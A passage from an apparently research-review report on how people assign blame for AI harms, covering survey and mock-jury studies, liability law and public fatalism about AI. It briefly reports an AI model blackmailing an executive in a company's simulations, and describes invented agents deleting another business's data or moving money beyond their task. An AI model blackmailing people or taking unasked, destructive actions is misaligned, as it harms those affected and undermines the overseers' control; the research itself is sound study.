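The 97 people in the remaining group read excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive. Hou and colleagues included these texts mainly to check that one reading session could change opinions at all. They had no control group for the warnings and instead compared the readers' answers before and after reading.

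Readers' average opinion of AI's effect on society fell by 0.4 on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of over 147,000 in favour of a change. They also lost confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). The reading session was evidently long enough to change some opinions, which makes humanlike wording's failure to do so more informative. However, some readers may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, since they answered the same question about society shortly before and shortly after an alarming text.

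Their views on who was responsible barely changed. The evidence of no shift was moderate for users (4.8) and for developers or deployers (3.3), and the result for the AI was inconclusive. This makes sense given the cases, since a story about a blackmailing AI is no reason to think differently about a student who copied the wrong answer.

On loss of control, the result was inconclusive, and the raw scores are easy to misread.

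| Articles | Score before reading | Score after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, humanlike wording | 3.17 | 2.88 |
| Language models, plain wording | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| Recommendation systems, humanlike wording | 3.19 | 2.44 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 3.18 | 2.49 |
| Warnings of catastrophe | 3.21 | 3.07 |

Every group's score for fear of losing control fell, even among people who had read a prediction of doom. This does not show that reading about AI made them less afraid, because the questions changed between the two measurements. Beforehand, participants responded to fairly mild statements, for example that people may become overly reliant on AI for important decisions. Afterwards they responded to stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI. People can agree with the first statement and doubt the second without having changed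 their minds.

Since all five groups answered the same questions at each stage, comparing them with one another is fairer. Their fear of losing control was almost equal at the start, and it was highest at the end among those who had read the warnings. This suggests that the warnings kept fear higher than it would otherwise have been, although Hou and colleagues didn't test that comparison. Readers of the language-model articles also finished above readers of the recommendation-system articles, whichever wording they saw, so an article's subject apparently mattered more than its verbs. One of the language-model articles was about how little anyone understands these systems, and one of the later questions covered the same topic.

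The same comparison supports the result on safety testing, for which the questions had also changed. Confidence rose slightly in all four neutral groups and fell only among people who had read the warnings.

### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

Some critics say that warnings of catastrophe distract people from the harm AI is already doing. A 2023 *Nature* editorial made this argument, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes it as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

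Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants saw five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

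In both the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This is better evidence than Hou and colleagues' result because it comes from far more people and includes a control group. If a few headlines can raise fear a little, the weeks of warnings before the polls of September 2026 may well have raised it too.

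The extinction headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they made people think AI more capable of causing present harms too. In the second, people who had seen the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They repeated the question in the third experiment with 4,800 new participants and did not find the drop again.

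In the third experiment, participants also thought present harms more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had seen. They rated the impact of the two about equally. This is surprising, since the catastrophe was the end of humanity, but people may use the top of a ten-point scale for anything very bad.

Participants rated each danger separately, so they never had to choose between them, as a parliament with limited time or a foundation with a fixed budget must. Freire and colleagues therefore read the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not in institutions, where funding and expertise are limited. The experiments also do not show which warnings, if any, would move people to act.

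### The mind people already see

Separating what people believe about AI from the wording they have just read makes the findings on humanlike AI easier to reconcile. Joo's first study did not vary how human the descriptions made the AI seem, yet participants who saw more of a mind in the AI blamed it more. Epstein and colleagues found the same in their first study, before they changed any wording. In Petersen and Almor's study, the quarter of students with the least experience of AI gave Dr. A.I. 60 points of responsibility on average, and the quarter with the most gave it 34. That 26-point gap is much larger than the one-point difference between the two wordings.

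Beliefs like these probably form over years of watching films and talking to chatbots, and reading a few edited pages may not be enough to change them. Hou and colleagues had participants describe a chatbot conversation in their own words, though they never asked directly how much of a mind participants saw in AI. Humanlike language increased no more among those who had read articles describing language models in humanlike terms than among those who had read plain ones. If the articles didn't change how people thought about AI, it's unclear how they could have changed whom people blamed.

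Joo's experiments varied what participants knew about the machine that had done the harm. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba likewise told people that the robot had meant to do it. Hou and colleagues instead changed the wording of background reading and then asked about unrelated cases. It isn't surprising that a description of the machine involved affects people's judgments of blame more than an article they read beforehand.

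This explanation may reverse cause and effect, because blaming an AI could lead people to see a mind in it. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's participants credited George with more feelings after reading that he had hurt Lucy on purpose. The students with little experience of AI may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to mind perception. Nguyen and colleagues found only a weak link between mind perception and legal fault, as distinct from moral blame.

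There is fairly good evidence that people blame a humanlike AI more, but much weaker evidence that they blame the company less as a result. The weaker evidence comes mostly from studies in which participants had to divide 100 points among the parties. In Nyilasy and colleagues' studies, participants even assigned a bank employee more of the responsibility when the employee's partner was an AI.

However, no company in these experiments defended itself by blaming its AI, the way Stanford's leaders did. When the people who chose an algorithm blame it, they might persuade some listeners or make them angrier.

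## A mock-jury experiment: where blame goes when the AI cannot be held at fault

Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot for promising a passenger a discount that wasn't available. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and made the airline pay $812, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

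An AI system isn't a legal person in American law, so it can't be a defendant, bear legal fault or pay compensation. A juror who thinks the AI did wrong has to put its share of the fault on somebody else. Real verdicts can't show how often this happens, because jurors never get the AI as an option. Nguyen and colleagues therefore had 199 mock jurors in the United States divide the fault for a harm, first with the AI on the list and then without it.

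### Four ways to lose $100,000

Each participant judged two of four invented cases. In every case, the victim loses $100,000 and sues both the AI's user and the company that developed and deployed it. Neither defendant meant any harm.

| Case | What the AI did | What the people did | Verdicts that put some fault on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked manuscript | Memorised an unpublished novel and reproduced long excerpts for strangers | The author emailed it as an ordinary PDF, and an editor uploaded it to the AI without asking | 39.6% |
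| Data loss | Deleted an online shop's records while fixing a restaurant's website | The shop's owner ran their shared server without backups, and the restaurant's owner never mentioned the shop's files | 37.1% |
| Fake kidnapping | Made one of several fake recordings of an influencer in distress, perhaps not the one a scammer used | A fan posted the recordings online, and her husband paid the scammer without phoning her | 15.6% |
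| Weight-loss plan | Wrote a safe diet with a warning for people with kidney disease | A friend suggested adding a weekly fast, and the victim ignored the warning | 9.5% |

Before judging anything, participants had to learn three tests for legal fault. A surgeon who operates with unwashed hands is at fault for a fatal infection because a careful surgeon would have washed them, the patient would otherwise have lived, and infection is a foreseeable result. The experiment then had three rounds:

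1. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI.
2. They learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault among the other three.
3. They learned some of the rules that turn fault into money, and divided it once more while a calculator showed the payout.

The participants differed from a real jury. Nguyen and colleagues recruited only people with at least a bachelor's degree, through Prolific, and about three in ten of those who opened the survey did not finish it. Those who did finish decided alone, whereas real jurors argue with one another, and a juror who blames the AI might persuade the others or change their own mind.

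### Who blamed the AI

In the first round, 36% of participants put some fault on the AI in at least one of their two cases. Of all the verdicts in that round, 25% put some fault on the AI, and two verdicts put all of it on the AI.

Jurors blamed the AI much more often in the manuscript and data cases, where the company had helped to cause the harm through its AI. The AI leaked the novel and deleted the files. In the other two cases, the company is cleared because its AI is. A doctor testifies that the diet did no damage, and nobody can show that the scammer used the AI's recording. So jurors probably just blamed the AI more where it had helped to cause the harm, but the experiment can't separate the AI's role from the company's because the two changed together. The few who blamed the AI for the fake kidnapping may have thought it should have refused to make the recording.

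The data case resembles the bakery case. An agent with a vague task and a password decides on its own to do something nobody asked for. Yet 63% of verdicts assigned the AI no fault, whereas Carro and Lagnado's participants heavily blamed an AI that chose to hack a bank. A clumsy deletion is less shocking than a robbery, and the jurors had been trained to look for a lack of reasonable care, an odd standard for software. Some still applied it to the AI, including one who wrote that the developer and the AI "both showed lack of care".

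Jurors who blamed the AI disagreed about how far it could be separated from its maker. One gave it 65% of the fault for the lost data, writing that "GenAIZ deserves the most blame because it deleted important business data without checking". This juror treated the AI as having acted on its own and saw no reason to blame the company separately, since the company had taken no direct part in the deletion. Another gave the AI 35% in the same case but saw it as under the company's control, writing that "it can only do that if the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

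Participants who saw more of a mind in AI blamed it hardly more than others did. The fault participants assigned to the AI had a correlation of 0.12 with such systems' perceived agency and 0.11 with their perceived capacity to feel pain and pleasure, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Either correlation could be due to chance, and the results rule out anything stronger than about 0.3.

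Joo found a clearer link, but he asked about the AI in the story, whereas Nguyen and colleagues asked about the chatbots participants use in their own lives. Two-thirds of their participants answered that these chatbots feel no pain or pleasure at all, and with so little variation in answers about feelings, any correlation would have been hard to detect. Their result suggests that a general tendency to humanise chatbots doesn't drive judgments of legal fault, but it is weaker evidence that the perceived mind of a particular AI doesn't matter.

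### Where the AI's share went

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when jurors who can no longer assign fault to the AI shift that fault to the victim or the user. They measure it against two benchmarks for where the fault should have gone.

In the first round, three jurors each assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. If the AI's share goes to the company, the company has 55% and the other two shares stay the same. Alternatively, the AI's share can be divided among the other three in proportion to their original shares. Dividing each of those shares by their total of 0.85 gives the author about 12%, the company 47% and the editor 41%.

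| | Author | Company | Editor | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three jurors | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Benchmark: the company absorbs the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Benchmark: everyone scales up in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second round, juror A | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second round, juror B | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second round, juror C | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Juror A's verdict shows no leakage by either benchmark. Juror B wrote that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility", and that verdict shows eight points of leakage by the first benchmark and none by the second.

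Juror C's blame leaked to the author and the editor by both benchmarks. The author finished 15 points above the full-absorption benchmark and 13 above the proportional one, and the editor finished 10 and 4 points above them. The company received 10 points fewer than when the AI was on the list. Redistributing the AI's 15 points could not have lowered the company's share, so juror C must also have reconsidered the case.

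Full absorption, which adds the AI's share of fault to the company's, fits the view that a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for its staff. Courts already do this with a human employee's share of fault. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court added the two. A mock juror who assigned the AI's share to its maker took the same view: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

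Proportional scaling suits people who think the AI's part in the harm belongs to no one and that everyone left should share it. American courts usually treat a bankrupt defendant's share this way. In one California case, two solvent defendants with 10% and 40% of the fault ended up with 20% and 80%. But neither of them had built and sold the bankrupt defendant, as an AI company does with its AI, so the comparison somewhat favors AI companies.

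By the full-absorption benchmark, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%). It went to the user alone in 31 of them, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional benchmark, blame leaked in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). This benchmark excludes the two verdicts that had given the AI all the blame, because the other parties' shares were zero and could not be scaled up. The two percentages add up to 100 only by coincidence.

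Most jurors who blamed the AI did not treat its fault as the company's. But most of the leakage by the first standard was what an even-handed split of the AI's share would produce. Only about a quarter of these verdicts left the victim or the user noticeably worse off than such a split would have. The experiment gives some support to the fear that people who blame a machine will excuse its maker, but much less than the 73% suggests.

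"Leakage" is also a loaded word, because it implies that the blame belonged to the company in the first place. Nguyen and colleagues say that they don't necessarily hold this view. Someone could reasonably think that the restaurant owner, who gave an agent the password to a shared server and told it to fix his website, should answer for what it did there. On that view, the user's larger share of the blame is appropriate.

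The figures are uncertain. The 97 verdicts came from 74 people, and sampling error alone could move the 27% by roughly nine points in either direction. No group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the shifts may be jurors changing their minds. Jurors were also much better at ranking the parties than at assigning them shares of fault. When a juror's answers to questions based on the Path Model implied that one party was worse, the juror gave that party at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons. When the answers implied that two parties were equally bad, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, which makes a leak of a few points hard to interpret.

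The victims in these cases were also partly at fault, because Nguyen and colleagues wrote the stories to bring the shares of fault close to certain legal cut-offs. In the second round, jurors gave the shop owner an average of 41% of the fault for losing his own data, and the man with the kidney condition 64%. Jurors would probably shift blame less often to a victim who had done nothing careless, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car.

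### Bending the facts to change the payout

Under some American rules, a single percentage point of fault can determine whether a victim recovers any money. Where the law bars recovery for victims who bear half the fault or more, a victim with 49% of the fault for a $100,000 loss can recover $51,000, while one with 50% gets nothing. Under other rules, victims who bear any fault recover nothing. Some rules also let victims collect the full amount they are owed from one defendant whose fault passes a certain level.

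Jurors who know how their findings affect the payout might adjust them to get the payout they want. In the third round, about two-thirds of participants learned a rule with a cut-off, and the rest learned only rules under which the payout changes in step with the fault. Participants moved the fault across a cut-off in 10 of 258 verdicts when they knew about it, and in 3 of 131 when they did not. None of the four rules had a clear effect by itself, but pooling them gave a shift of about four percentage points in the victim's favour, which was only just statistically significant.

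The participants who did move a share of fault across a payout threshold never mentioned the money. One lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, called it "a small adjustment" and repeated the reasons from the round before. Another raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, which was not in the story. Participants could earn a bonus for persuasive explanations, which gave them a reason to discuss the facts and leave out the payouts.

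Few people seem to adjust their findings of fault to get the victim compensated, at least in a written experiment. But participants had little reason to do so. They did not know whether the user could afford to pay, while real jurors may well guess that a restaurant owner has less money than an AI company. Under the rule that denies compensation to any victim with any fault, fewer than a quarter of the relevant verdicts put the victim's fault between 1% and 20%, where a small change would have saved the claim. An experiment with a user who cannot pay and a sympathetic victim in the room would be a stronger test.

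### A proposed remedy

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause a harm that can't be divided. Under this rule, a victim can collect everything owed from any one of them. Nevada and Oregon already make a similar exception to their usual liability rules for certain toxic waste spills.

The manuscript case shows what this would achieve. Suppose the editor has no money. The author can then recover these amounts from the company:

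| Second-round division (author, company, editor) | Company owes only its own share | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 55, 35 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12, 47, 41 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25, 30, 45 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Under the remedy, fault that leaks to the editor no longer costs the author anything, but fault that leaks to the author still does, which is why the last row is $15,000 lower than the first. In 24% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, fault leaked only to the victim, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal wouldn't help in those cases.

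The remedy would also fail if jurors found no fault in the company at all. The juror who put 65% on the AI and nothing separate on its maker came close to that. A rule that counted the AI's conduct as the company's own would prevent both failures, but it would settle by law the question on which these jurors disagreed. Nguyen and colleagues concede that their remedy could burden small AI firms and slow innovation, but they think the stronger incentive to prevent harm is worth it.

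### American and European law

Nguyen and colleagues report that no American jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products. From January 2027, Colorado will divide fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases that involve automated decisions. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect in January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. The European Union's new product liability directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), treats AI software as a product and its provider as a manufacturer, who must compensate people injured by a defect even if the provider was not careless. The directive covers products that reach the market after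 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. By June only about a third had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

California's law rules out Air Canada's argument, but blame can still shift as it did in the experiment. Defendants may present evidence about "the comparative fault of any other person or entity", according to an analysis from the California Legislature, so a company that can't blame its chatbot can still blame the customer who used it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded by arguing that an AI acted autonomously, so the law mostly guards against that argument succeeding in the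 future.

The European directive resembles the remedy that Nguyen and colleagues want. Companies that share liability for a defective product jointly owe the full amount, and a company can't reduce what it owes because a third party also contributed to the harm. The victim's compensation therefore wouldn't fall if blame shifted to the user. It could still fall if blame shifted to the victim, because a company can owe less when the victim was negligent.

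The directive also partly closes Matthias's responsibility gap, since manufacturers stay liable for defects that arise when a product under their control keeps learning after it is sold. They can normally avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove that defence for particular kinds of product. Matthias's stranded executive would still get nothing, because he lost only money, and the directive covers injury, damaged property and the loss of private data.

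For the same reason, the directive would probably compensate none of the four victims in the experiment. The author lost a book deal and the husband lost his savings to a scammer, both purely financial losses. The shop lost business data, which the directive excludes. Only the man with kidney damage suffered a kind of harm that it covers, but the AI's advice to him was safe.

In a European parliamentary debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new AI liability legislation, while the centre-right argued that the EU's existing AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). One Green member compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The new directive already covers injuries caused by a defective charger or AI system, but it wouldn't help a shopkeeper whose business records an AI agent had deleted.

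## Interviews and open answers: what people say about responsibility and powerlessness

In most of the polls and experiments on blame, researchers supplied the list of culprits. When people answer in their own words, researchers learn whom they blame unprompted and why, but can seldom tell how many others reason the same way. Some of the most detailed work of this kind comes from the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how the public thinks about social issues and advises campaigners on what to say.

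### A good tool in bad hands

*Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021) draws on 25 two-hour interviews with members of the American public. The interviews focused on predictive algorithms, which use past data to forecast things like where crime will happen, and on their use in policing, child welfare and health care. The researchers looked for the assumptions behind people's answers but don't report how many interviewees shared each one, so "people think" could refer to 20 of the 25 or to eight.

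The interviewees mostly saw technology as objective and its makers as well-meaning. When AI did harm, they attributed it to a glitch or to somebody using it with bad intentions. They thought the main responsibility for keeping AI ethical lay with users, who should get some training, and technology companies, which should check their own products. They wanted government to watch for wrongdoers. In Porter and colleagues' terms, they gave companies a role-responsibility to prevent harm but didn't much blame them for causing it.

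FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a public that tends to "blame the person using it, not the technology itself", nor the companies behind it. This is hard to reconcile with YouGov's polls, in which more than half of respondents blamed a company for a chatbot's mistake and only 3% blamed customers.

The age of the evidence probably explains part of the conflict. The 2026 account of public thinking closely follows the 2021 one, which relied on interviews conducted before ChatGPT existed. Wording may also explain some of the conflict. When a police force relies on an algorithm to decide where to patrol, "the person using it" is a deployer, and YouGov's respondents readily blamed deployers. Either way, the claim that Americans blame users over companies is a doubtful guide to opinion in 2026.

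Most of the newer FrameWorks research tested messages. According to its methods supplement, the FrameWorks Institute held 100 short interviews in December 2022 and August 2024, led six online group discussions with 36 people in all, and ran experiments in which 7,867 adults read a short message or none before answering questions. Two messages differed mainly in who had a duty to act, "our government" or all of us "as a society". Neither is among the approaches FrameWorks later recommended.

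The experiments also measured people's confidence that the government, companies or society as a whole would act to reduce bias in AI. This comes close to measuring powerlessness, but only about bias. Someone could be quite confident that bias will be addressed and still think that nobody can stop a company from building a superhuman system.

### Fatalism about robots and fatalism about money

Conklin and colleagues' interviewees assumed that AI only ever gets better. Some concluded that machines would almost inevitably replace people in many activities, while others thought society should prevent this. Their answers depended on how they defined intelligence. A computer with access to the whole internet seemed bound to surpass humans if intelligence meant storing information, but humans seemed irreplaceable if it meant feeling and creativity. One interviewee found the idea of robots caring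 for children or the sick as unrealistic as "a dress made of water".

The same person could sound fatalistic about detective work and confident about nursing, so her answer to a single survey question about whether AI will replace humans depends on which activity she has in mind.

Conklin and colleagues, though, use the word "fatalism" to mean resignation to inequality, which people could also feel about things other than AI. Interviewees expected the rich to buy the best AI and the poor to make do with machines where they once had human doctors or carers. The researchers worried that people would see this as natural and impossible to change.

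FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners, attributes fatalism to seeing AI as humanlike. It advises campaigners to distinguish AI from human thinking because doing so "reduces fatalism and fear". In the group discussions and interviews, some participants argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day "take over". After reading that AI isn't conscious, they seemed reassured and began to talk about AI as something humans can control.

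This is weak evidence about fatalism. The reassured participants had just read a message from their interviewers and may have said they felt reassured out of politeness. The effect may also be uncommon, since only 21% of the 250 people in a pilot survey said reading a short definition of AI had changed their understanding of it.

A bigger problem is that the reassurance rests on a poor argument. A machine doesn't need to be conscious to escape control, just as the bookkeeper's agent didn't need to be conscious to send away the bakery's tax money. The message made participants feel that humans were in control, but it didn't give anyone more control. FrameWorks counts this change as a success because it considers the fear that AI is an existential threat a misconception that distracts from bias and injustice. Someone who takes loss of control seriously could say the participants were talked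 out of a reasonable worry.

### Resigned, but in favour of rules

Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson, three researchers at Swiss management schools, expected to find people in denial about AI. For *Risk Denial in the Age of AI* (2026), they interviewed a convenience sample of 13 people from finance, technology, public administration and civil society. Each participant read about one of three invented crises: a discriminatory algorithm, a leak of personal data, or a blackout caused by an AI system meant to relieve an energy shortage. Later, participants read a newspaper headline on the same subject. They filled in a questionnaire before the scenario, after it and after the headline, and gave interviews along the way. Two researchers coded every interview independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

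Participants knew about many of the risks but pushed them to the back of their minds because they saw no alternative and no way to influence what happened. "Why expend the effort?" one asked. Meier and colleagues call this attitude resigned acceptance. Most participants pictured a future in which multinational corporations held more power, while other people lost jobs, privacy and human contact.

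Yet the same group strongly supported regulation. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average agreement that AI companies need stricter rules was 8.25 at the start, 9.42 after the scenario and 9.33 at the end. The final median was 10, so at least seven people gave the highest score. Resignation was so common in this small group that some of those seven almost certainly felt it too.

People can feel powerless themselves and still want stricter rules, since they may think a parliament could act. The questionnaire also asked only whether stricter rules are necessary, not whether people expect them. One participant suggested penalties for irresponsible corporations. Someone who expects penalties to work isn't entirely fatalistic, even if they feel powerless.

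The starting score of 8.25 is more informative than the rise. Every participant read about an AI disaster and there was no comparison group, so the score may have risen only because bad news makes people want rules. Translation or editing has probably changed people's words, since hardly anyone says that "a sense of being stuck is experienced", and that is a problem in a study of how people talk. We also can't tell from 13 hand-picked people how common resignation is in Switzerland or anywhere else.

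### Loss of control comes up, but seldom first

Larger studies have counted people's answers to open questions. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025. The 57% who rated AI's risks to society as high explained why in their own words, and the researchers sorted the explanations into categories, sometimes placing one answer in several. The most common concern, at 27%, was that AI would erode human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy. Misinformation came up in 18% of answers, people's ability to control AI in 17%, and the use of AI for crime and other bad purposes in 11%.

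Only people who saw high risks explained their answers, so the 17% comes to about one in ten American adults. Pew recruits its respondents at random, so its results give some indication of how common a view is, unlike most research based on people's own words. The figure is still probably too low, because open questions tend to produce underestimates.

The category is also broader than loss of control. A man in his sixties wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI", and that the technology would outpace people's ability to anticipate its effects. His worry is closer to passive loss of control, in which people stop making the decisions because nobody keeps up. He didn't describe a machine that resists being switched off.

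In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) compared 330 members of the American public with 100 "influencers", the people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential in AI. They conclude that the public fears AI getting out of control while the influencers emphasise regulation, but their counts only partly support this contrast.

Participants first wrote down their fears and hopes, which two of the researchers grouped into themes. Lost jobs had the most mentions (144), followed by irresponsible use of AI (66) and misinformation (55). AI becoming uncontrollable came fourth, with 49.

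Concern about control was more prominent in a second exercise. Participants read some of the influencers' views, then repeatedly chose between pairs of goals drawn from the influencers' interviews, as if deciding which to spend money on. Of 40 goals, not letting AI operate without human oversight ranked third, the highest of any goal based on a fear, and preventing AI from destroying humanity ranked sixth. Participants were choosing from a list that somebody else had written, and concern about control is similarly more prominent in polls that name the danger.

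The contrast over regulation is also doubtful. The public ranked "strict guardrails" fourth and the fear that strict regulation would slow AI down last. The influencers' most common theme was jobs, and regulation came under their third. Moreira and colleagues suggest that influencers stress regulation to draw attention away from making money, but counting themes in magazine interviews can't reveal a motive. Fewer than a third of the people on the list worked in industry anyway.

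In April 2026, YouGov used an AI program to interview 1,184 Americans, asking each person up to 12 questions. The first was what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. AI software then sorted the conversations into themes. One in five people raised long-term existential risk, a theme that included AI escaping human control. The participants may be friendlier to AI than most Americans, because they were willing to chat with an AI interviewer and 63% of them talked about everyday uses of AI.

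AI researchers mention loss of control much less often. About 4,000 of them, from over 90 countries, answered the question "What worries you most about AI?", and Karanam, at University College London, coded the answers by hand.

| Study | Who answered | What they were asked | Share who raised the theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues | US adults who rated AI's risks as high | Why they gave that rating | Control of AI: 17% |
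| Moreira and colleagues | 330 US adults | Their fears and hopes | AI becoming uncontrollable: 15% at most |
| YouGov | 1,184 Americans talking to an AI interviewer | What they would tell AI companies' leaders | Existential risk, including escape from control: 20% |
| Karanam | About 4,000 AI researchers | What worries them most | Alignment and control: 4%; existential risk: 3% |

The researchers' low figures don't mean that they consider AI safe, because they were asked what worried them most, which invites a single answer. Their answers covered about 50 topics, and even the most common, malicious use, reached only 11%. YouGov's figure is probably the highest because a conversation leaves time for several concerns. Roughly a tenth to a fifth of Americans seem to bring up loss of control unprompted, depending on how long they get to talk. Fox News found far fewer such fears, but its open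 question asked voters how they felt about AI in general.

### Companies, criminals, "us healthcare workers" and everybody

In YouGov's interviews, 32% of people talked about corporate responsibility and 19% about governance. Companies were likely to come up often because the opening question addressed their leaders. A woman aged 25–34 wanted strict rules from governments and a global watchdog, without the companies' involvement, because she didn't trust them to set profit aside. A woman over 55 didn't want Elon Musk or Sam Altman to shape how her government acts, and wrote that "we, as society, need to determine that now".

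Both women were deciding who should hold power over AI, not blaming anyone for a past harm. They wanted less power for the firms they presumably thought most able to do damage. Conklin and colleagues' 2021 interviewees, by contrast, were content to let technology companies police themselves. Trust may have fallen since then, but a question addressed to company leaders may also attract complaints about companies.

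Some of Pew's respondents attributed the harm to the people who use AI. A woman in her thirties wrote that much of humanity is "inclined to seek the path of least resistance", and that people need obstacles to form their character. In her view, AI does harm because ordinary people choose the easy option, so nearly everybody shares the responsibility. A regulator could do little about that. A man in his forties was concerned about criminals, who could fake a person's voice or frame innocent people. The police could do more about those crimes.

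One health worker in the *Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* study feared that AI would misdiagnose patients and that "us healthcare workers will be liable for their mistakes". The worker expects to be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The worker also distinguishes between making a mistake and being liable for it, two senses of responsibility that polls tend to conflate.

A man interviewed by YouGov came close to describing a responsibility gap. He wanted AI to remain a tool because using it to replace human judgment "can remove accountability".

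None of the people quoted here blamed the AI itself, although participants in scenario experiments often do. The researchers chose the quotations, so this is only weak evidence of a difference. But the people quoted were mostly talking about the future of AI in general, and it is easier to blame a machine for a particular act, such as a bank robbery, than for the direction of a whole industry.

### What "it can't be stopped" can mean

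Suppose the bakery's owner, after paying her tax penalty, says that there's no stopping AI. She might mean that technology always advances, that the software company makes too much money from its agents to withdraw them, or that if she gives hers up, the bakery across the road will still keep its own. She might also just mean that nobody has ever asked bakers what they think. The research contains versions of all these views and a few others.

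| What keeps AI going | An example | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The nature of technology | Interviewees who assumed that AI only ever improves (Conklin and colleagues) | Nothing |
| Profit | A participant who expected firms to prefer AI to staff because it needs no health insurance or time off (Moreira and colleagues) | Taxes, penalties or liability that make it less profitable |
| Competition | An influencer's fear of a widening divide between democratic and authoritarian countries (Moreira and colleagues) | An agreement between the rivals |
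| Slow government | The man who thought society would regulate too late (Kennedy and colleagues) | Faster lawmaking |
| Dependence | Participants who found it hard to imagine disconnecting from AI (Meier and colleagues) | Services that work without it |
| One's own lack of influence | "Why expend the effort?" (Meier and colleagues) | A real say in the decision |

Of these explanations, only the belief that technology drives itself implies that AI is unstoppable whatever people do. Under the others, whether AI can be stopped depends on the circumstances. Someone who blames profit can expect a new law to help, while someone who blames foreign rivals may think the same law would make matters worse.

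Competition between countries is the most familiar explanation in politics for why AI can't be stopped, and President Trump gave it as his objection to slowing down. Members of the public rarely bring it up in their own words. In their open answers, Moreira and colleagues' participants mentioned global conflict 17 times, compared with 144 mentions of lost jobs, and they ranked avoiding AI competition between democratic and authoritarian countries 39th out of 40 goals. The race may be more an argument that leaders make than a reason ordinary people feel resigned. But the researchers in these studies didn't ask people directly why AI can't be stopped, and some people may rank a goal low because they think it is hopeless.

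Reports of lacking personal influence over AI are much easier to find. In Pew's survey, 57% of adults said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and 13% said they had a lot. The share who wanted more control rose from 55% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, while 17% were comfortable with the control they had. Governments can address this kind of powerlessness without stopping AI. Taiwan, for example, held a national online deliberation in which members of the public discussed policies on deepfakes.

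What people mean by "it can't be stopped" should also affect whom they blame. On the Path Model, people blame someone for an unintended harm only if that person could have prevented it. Someone who thinks AI advances by its nature should therefore blame nobody for its existence, only for careless uses of it. Someone who thinks companies press on because it pays should blame them for each new harm, since they could have chosen otherwise. These two people can give a pollster the same answer about whether advanced AI is coming, even if one is resigned to it and the other is furious at the companies building it.

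## Surveys on whether advanced AI is seen as inevitable

Most Americans who expect advanced AI to arrive still want somebody to control it. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The survey's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

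The survey asked about two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" pursues complex goals by itself and performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI" far exceeds the best human performance at nearly every mental task.

| Opinion | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
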